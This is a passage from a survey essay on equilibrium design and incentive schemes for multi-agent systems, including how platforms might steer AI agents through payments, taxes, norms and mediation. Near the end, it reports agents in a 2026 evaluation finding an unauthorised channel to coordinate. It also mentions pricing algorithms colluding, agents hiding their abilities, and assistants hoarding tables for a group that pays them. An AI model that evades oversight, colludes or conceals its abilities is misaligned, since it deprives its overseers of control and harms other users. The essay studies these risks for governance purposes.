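| Who pays the tax for discharging | Average profit of firm 1 | Average profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| firm 1 only | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| both firms | 0.2 | 0.2 |
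| each firm in alternate rounds | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Hyland and colleagues object to both static schemes, arguing that taxing one firm is unfair and taxing both wastes profit. They recommend alternating between the firms, which requires memory, as both fair and efficient. This is right if firms count their average profits. But in the example each firm's formula is "always (profit minus tax)", so only its worst round counts. A firm that has to clean every other round has the same worst round as one that always cleans, so by its own measure it gains nothing from alternation.

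With the same formula, a static tax on both firms keeps the river clean from the first round in every equilibrium, because one taxed discharge permanently lowers a firm's worst-round payoff. Static taxes therefore failed to prevent a first jam in the corridor as much because the carts were indifferent to single rounds as because the payments did not depend on past play.

To find dynamic incentives, Hyland and colleagues add the regulator to the game as a player whose moves are tax tables and who moves just before the others in each round. A dynamic scheme is then a strategy for this player. If one good equilibrium is enough, the algorithm looks for a scheme and an equilibrium together, and the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. If all equilibria must be good, the algorithm has to find a scheme first and then test it against every equilibrium. This extra step raises the upper bound to 3EXPTIME,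 but the problem may be easier than that, since the proven lower bound is 2EXPTIME. For static schemes, the complexity is 2EXPTIME in both cases.

These bounds do not settle the question left open in 2023, because the players have different preferences and the regulator chooses from a finite list of tax tables. The definition of success is also weaker than strong implementation, because it does not require an equilibrium to exist.

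### Forbidding actions

Incentives leave every action available to the players, whereas a norm can remove some of them. Perelli (2019), in *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*, models a norm as a finite-state machine that disables some of the players' actions in each round. In his example, two computers share files through a server, and the designer wants them never to download at the same time. Each computer downloads one round after the other uploads, so the norm only needs to bar one computer from uploading in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. The same norm would prevent jams in the corridor by letting cart A go only in even rounds and cart B only in odd ones.

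If the norm may disable any action, it can enforce any property that some run satisfies. In every round, it leaves each player only the action that continues that run. No player can then deviate, so the result is the only Nash equilibrium. Deciding whether such a norm exists is PSPACE-complete, because the players' goals no longer matter and the designer only has to find a suitable run. In the harder and more realistic case, the designer can disable only certain actions, and a suitable norm may not exist even when some run satisfies the property. Finding a norm with at least one good equilibrium is then 2EXPTIME-complete, and Perelli gives a 3EXPTIME upper bound for making all equilibria good.

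He also considers two ways of charging for norms. In the first, the designer pays once for each action that the norm is able to disable, much as the budget for a reward scheme counts each entry in the table once. In the second, disabling an action uses energy every time. A generator supplies c units per round, a battery holds at most c_max, and the stored energy changes from l to

l′ = min(c_max, l + c − energy used in the round).

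Under the norm, the battery must never run empty. This version includes the running expenses that equilibrium design leaves out, and its complexity bounds are the same as for norms without energy costs.

Perelli's designer still has to know what the players want in order to work out their equilibria. *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Alechina, De Giacomo, Perelli and colleagues (2022), removes this requirement because the designer of an open system often doesn't know what agents built by other organisations want. The designer's objectives instead concern what groups of agents can bring about, whatever the others do. A permission might be that ambulances can always park in their places at a hospital, which a norm can secure by barring everyone else from those places. A prohibition might be that a group of young offenders cannot organise a road race. The norm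 should ban only that group from driving fast, since a general ban would also slow the ambulances. Finding a norm takes at most doubly exponential time for permissions and triply exponential time for prohibitions.

These norms make violations impossible. Alechina and colleagues distinguish them from norms that attach a sanction, such as a fine, to a violation. Such a fine is in effect a tax, and it deters only players who mind paying it more than they value the violation.

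### Changing what the players want

*Repairing Multi-Player Games* (Almagor, Avni and Kupferman, 2015) goes further and modifies the players' objectives. According to Perelli, the aim is to give a game an equilibrium it lacks or to improve the players' welfare, and each modification has a cost. For example, in the game where one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ, giving the second player the first one's goal creates two equilibria. The paper also studies repairs that redirect the game's transitions or take control of some of the players.

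In the corridor, a designer could replace each cart's goal with "never jam". A cart can achieve this by itself, by always waiting, so no equilibrium would contain a jam. (The carts might then wait for ever, which a more careful goal would have to prevent.) The four instruments compare as follows when the principal wants every equilibrium to be free of jams from the start:

| Instrument | Can it rule out every jam? | What the principal needs |
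|---|---|---|
| payments by state | no, at any budget | knowledge of the players' payoffs, and funds |
| taxes with a memory | yes if the carts care only about averages, no if getting through comes first | knowledge of the players' preferences, a record of their actions, and authority to charge them |
| norms that disable actions | yes, whatever the carts want | control over which actions are available |
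| new goals | yes | access to the players' objectives |

Payments are the weakest instrument but the easiest to impose, since they never lower a player's reward. Taxes and norms need authority over players who would rather be without them. A cart that miscalculates may jam in spite of a tax, but a norm that stops it from moving in odd rounds prevents the jam even if it miscalculates. For the same reason, a norm can work without any knowledge of the players' goals, which payments and taxes require. Rewriting those goals requires the most access, which the designer of an open system is unlikely to have, since the designer often cannot even find out the goals of other people's agents.

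## Mechanism design and the governance of AI agents

The designer of an open system could ask the agents' owners what they want, but the owners may have reasons to lie. Mechanism design deals with this problem. An auctioneer, for example, does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and looks for rules under which every bidder does best by telling the truth. Economists call such rules incentive compatible. Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, point out that no rules can achieve the desired behaviour for players with arbitrary preferences. The field therefore usually assumes that money simply adds to the value a player places on the outcome.

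Equilibrium design differs from mechanism design in that it starts from an existing game. Gutierrez and colleagues add that a mechanism designer judges the result by the players' payoffs, while the principal in their model cares mainly about a temporal property that the players ignore. In the corridor example, the carts' payoffs depend on how many passes they make, and jams do not directly affect them.

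They do not require incentive compatibility either, and explain that the principal may want to reward some players and treat the rest unfairly. This reason concerns fairness rather than honesty, and the welfare thresholds in the journal article address fairness. Honesty does not come up because the principal already knows every payoff and the players report nothing.

The corridor shows how much depends on this knowledge. Paying cart A 1 in the state "B passes" ended the jams when A also earned 1 for passing. Suppose that passing is really worth 2 to A. Cart B can hold A to an average of 1 by always going, so a run that alternates between A passing and a jam is an equilibrium. Overpaying is no safer. If passing is worth 1 and the scheme pays 2, B can hold A to 1 by always waiting, and a run that alternates between B passing and a jam is an equilibrium. In general, if passing is worth v to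 A and the payment is p, jams can take up a share of

|v − p| / max(v, p)

of the rounds in equilibrium. Only an exact match rules them out.

The principal also cannot rely on what A reports. Suppose passing is worth 1 to A and the principal pays whatever figure A names. A loses nothing by naming 2, because it can still secure an average of 1, and it now earns 2 whenever B passes. The exaggeration makes recurring jams possible again. An incentive-compatible scheme would have to remove A's reason to exaggerate.

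### What the authors say about AI

Gutierrez and colleagues say little about AI. They mention AI agents as possible players and compare reward schemes with norms and with repairs to the players' goals. They stress that a reward scheme leaves the agents' goals and choices unchanged and influences behaviour only indirectly. The University of Sussex's *Foundations of Software Systems (FoSS)* page lists Gutierrez's publications, most of them on logic, games and verification and none on AI policy.

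Their plans for future work are closer to current AI. The journal article proposes a reward scheme with memory, run by a finite-state machine as dynamic taxes are. Guessing a scheme and checking it would not carry over directly, because a budget allows only finitely many payment tables but the machine could be any size. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, use a similar device called a reward machine, which could, for instance, reward a robot for delivering a parcel only if the robot picked it up first. Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that reward machines, together with games that involve chance, could connect equilibrium design to multi-agent reinforcement learning.

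They also expect efficient software, perhaps as an extension of their verification tool EVE, because equilibrium design is computationally much easier than rational verification with LTL goals. Gutierrez and colleagues had written the same in 2019, so the software was still only planned five years later. Extending EVE would take more than a small addition, because it analyses players with LTL goals, while equilibrium design needs punishment values for mean payoffs.

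### What a platform would have to know

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. (Julian Gutierrez's University of Oxford page lists Lewis Hammond as a past student.) A booking platform might want tables to keep becoming free for other people, which is the kind of recurring property that GR(1) can express. To encourage this, the platform could offer credits to assistants that hold no more than one reservation.

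To apply the theory, the platform would first need a finite model of the whole system. If each assistant can be in one of ten situations, twenty assistants have 10²⁰ joint states, and the payment table has twenty entries for each state. The complexity results measure difficulty against the size of this joint game, so even an algorithm that is fast by that measure would be too slow to use here. The budget also becomes hard to interpret, because a short rule such as "one credit for holding at most one table" fills a huge number of entries, each of which counts towards the cost.

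The platform would also need to know what the assistants are worth to their users, and a wrong figure can make a scheme fail, as it did in the corridor. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) relaxes this assumption by studying a system that has to infer the other agents' preferences and how they learn. It proves that suitable incentives can still recover social welfare, though welfare is a different target from a temporal property. Agents may hide their abilities as well as their preferences, so *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) calls for contracts that induce agents to reveal what they can do, and for audits triggered by anomalies in their behaviour.

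In the model, every player sees everything the others do. Many equilibria depend on this, because players can punish a deviation only if they notice it and know who is responsible. An assistant on the booking platform may see that a table has gone but not who took it. Some threats of punishment then fail, and the equilibria the platform has computed are no longer correct.

There is no general way to compute the right incentives when information is imperfect. In a footnote to the 2019 paper, Gutierrez and colleagues note that mean-payoff games with imperfect information are generally undecidable, so no program can answer every case correctly. The journal article leaves the search for solvable special cases to future work. Hyland and colleagues avoid the problem in their contracts for a principal with a partial view because their players choose only once, so there are finitely many outcomes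 to examine.

### What the agents would have to do

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects that the rewards and penalties used in human contracts rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack because they maximise whatever they are programmed to. Equilibrium design requires only that a payment affect whatever the agent maximises, even if the agent is not self-interested. An assistant told to keep its user's costs down has a reason to respond to a fee, but one told to get the best restaurant table at any price does not.

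*Governing AI Agents* also argues that incentives address the wrong problem, because agents often do harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. The two can be hard to tell apart, as in one set of experiments that Hammond and colleagues describe. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark, groups of language-model agents fish from a shared lake, graze a common pasture or manage industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. The agents may have overused the resource because each gained by doing so, in which case a payment for restraint could help. Or they may have failed to foresee the collapse, in which case a payment might change little. GovSim's survival rates do not separate these explanations. An experiment that varied only the payments would test the theory more directly.

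Even agents that respond to payments may never settle into an equilibrium. Suppose the principal pays each cart 1 whenever the other passes. Both carts then earn 1 in every round in which either passes, and the jams eventually stop in every equilibrium, so the scheme achieves strong implementation. But if each cart chooses the best reply to the other's last move, both wait after a jam and both go after an empty round. They then jam every second round forever and never benefit from the scheme.

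Agents built on language models often choose their outputs partly by chance, whereas the players in equilibrium design cannot randomise, so a scheme's guarantee may not hold for such agents. In the earlier scheme that pays only cart A, suppose that passing is worth 1 to A. If B can toss a coin in every round to decide whether to go, it can hold A to an average of 1/2. A run that alternates between A passing and a jam is then an equilibrium, because B can threaten to toss coins if A deviates. The principal can restore the guarantee, at double the cost, by also paying A 1 in the state "empty", because A can then secure 1 by always waiting.

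Hyland's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), supervised by Wooldridge and Gutierrez, relaxes the assumption of perfect rationality. In its second part, agents weigh the benefit of a decision against the mental effort of departing from their beliefs and habits. Hyland defines a new kind of equilibrium for such agents, including in games where they see only part of what happens, and discusses how to design incentives for them.

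The last assumption is that agents do not act as a group. The theory covers tacit collusion, because firms that keep prices high for fear of a price war are in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Pricing algorithms may already be colluding in this way. Hammond and colleagues report that German petrol stations began to adopt such algorithms in 2017, and that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. But equilibrium design does not cover agents that deviate together or share their rewards. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent would accept less than its punishment value, but it might if another agent made up the difference. An assistant could then give up the platform's credits and hoard tables for a group that compensates it.

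A regulator cannot assume that isolating agents will prevent them from coordinating. According to *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), about 1,200 agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 were supposed to work separately, but found an unauthorised channel and began to coordinate. The journal article leaves to future work the design of reward schemes for players who form coalitions. According to the University of Sussex page, Gutierrez has since co-written papers on the core (the outcomes that no group of players can profitably abandon) and on side payments between agents with limited resources.

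### Learning incentives by simulation

A designer who cannot analyse a game may still be able to simulate it. Mguni and colleagues do this with two nested loops. In the inner loop, simulated agents learn by trial and error under a given set of incentives until their behaviour settles. The outer loop uses the result to choose the next incentives to try. It does this with Bayesian optimisation, which uses past trials to estimate which untested option is most promising and so keeps the number of computationally demanding trials low.

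In one experiment, Mguni and colleagues simulated part of London's road network, with 8 junctions and 13 roads. After 150 trials, the program had found three roads on which tolls would reduce congestion. In another, it steered 2,000 agents across a map until their distribution closely matched the designer's target. A payment table for the joint states of 2,000 agents would be impossible to write down, but the program could handle that many because each agent reacted to the density of the crowd around it rather than to every other agent separately.

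The designer must still know the agents' own rewards or have a good approximation of them. Mguni and colleagues prove convergence only for Markov potential games. In these games, there is a single function that changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes strategy, so any agent who improves its own payoff also increases this function. The proof also assumes that such a function still exists after the designer adds incentives. That is true if every agent receives the same extra reward, but not for every incentive that their definition allows. For example, if two agents with no other rewards receive the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors, no such function exists.

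In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) use a similar pair of loops but also let the principal decide how many agents to recruit. They test the method on Clean-up, a game in which harvesters collect apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean. Their test has five harvesters, and the principal can hire up to five cleaners and pay them by taxing the harvest. A contract is acceptable only if the harvesters do no worse than before and the cleaners do not lose by taking part.

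Each trial requires retraining all the agents, so Molina Concha and colleagues limited the search to 20 trials, including 10 initial designs, and repeated it with five random seeds. Under the best contract, all five cleaners were hired and the tax was 4%. The harvesters' return rose from 30.27 to 49.96, a 65% increase, while the cleaners' utility was 0.28, barely above the minimum of zero. This contract would score poorly on the egalitarian measure in the journal article.

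Simulation lacks two guarantees that equilibrium design can offer. First, each simulation shows only the behaviour that the agents happened to learn. If simulated carts learn to take turns, the designer gets no warning that a permanent jam is also an equilibrium, so the test is closer to weak than to strong implementation. Second, a good contract may still exist even if 20 trials fail to find one, whereas an exhaustive search of reward schemes can prove that no scheme within the budget works. More broadly, *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) argues that recent reconstructions of multi-agent theory still lack the incentive-compatibility results and impossibility theorems that took thirty years to obtain in the original theory.

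Both experiments use simple learning agents. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that no one had yet really transferred learned incentives to language-model agents, or to real-world settings where agents can be monitored and rewarded. They recommend scaling up methods by which agents learn to reward one another. They also warn that if independent companies build the agents for their own purposes, a designer is unlikely to succeed by changing the agents' objectives or by requiring them all to learn in the same way.

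### Paying the owners instead

If an agent might not respond to a payment, the designer can pay its owner instead. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, a 2026 preprint by Madmon and Tennenholtz, treats the choice of which agent to deploy as a game between owners. A table gives each owner's expected payoff for every combination of agents, so the game is finite even if the agents are too complicated to model. A mediator, such as the platform that hosts the agents, can pay the owners, restrict their choices or recommend a combination.

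In one invented example, two firms use AI agents to bargain over a contract. Each firm chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and firm 2 can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. In the only equilibrium, both choose the cheap model, firm 2 uses the tool, and each firm gets 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, firm 1 would get 3.91 and firm 2 would get 4.23. If the platform bans the tool, both firms still choose the cheap model, but firm 1 gets 4.62 and firm 2 gets 3.85. The ban raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47 but leaves firm 2 slightly worse off.

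A promise of payment can change agents' choices without costing anything. In another example, the two firms' agents can negotiate in free-form language or in a structured format. If the formats differ, each firm loses 2. If both use free-form language, firm 1 gets 5 and firm 2 gets 3. If both use the structured format, firm 1 gets 3 and firm 2 gets 5. The platform promises 8 to any firm that chooses free-form language when the other does not. Each firm then does better with free-form language whatever the other chooses, so both choose it and the platform pays nothing. Under the cost measure of Gutierrez and colleagues, the same promise would use 16 units of budget.

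Madmon and Tennenholtz also apply their approach to data from bargaining between language models. Two owners each choose one of 13 models, and the payoffs are averages over many bargaining situations. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium pairs Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gives the owners a total of about 0.073. If the platform allows only Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash, there is again only one equilibrium, and its total is 11.26% higher. Excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash is necessary because allowing it creates a second equilibrium, in which both owners choose it and the total is lower than without a mediator.

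Offering vouchers works better. The platform recommends a pair of models, drawn at random from a suitable distribution, and gives the owners credits if both follow the recommendation. This raises the total by 29.6% to 0.0952, and the expected cost of the vouchers is 0.0073, about a third of the gain. Madmon and Tennenholtz calculated these figures from the payoff table and did not offer vouchers to real owners. Like a weak implementation, the recommendation need not rule out other equilibria. Newer models have also replaced those in the table, and a platform would have to measure the payoffs again whenever owners gained access to a new model.
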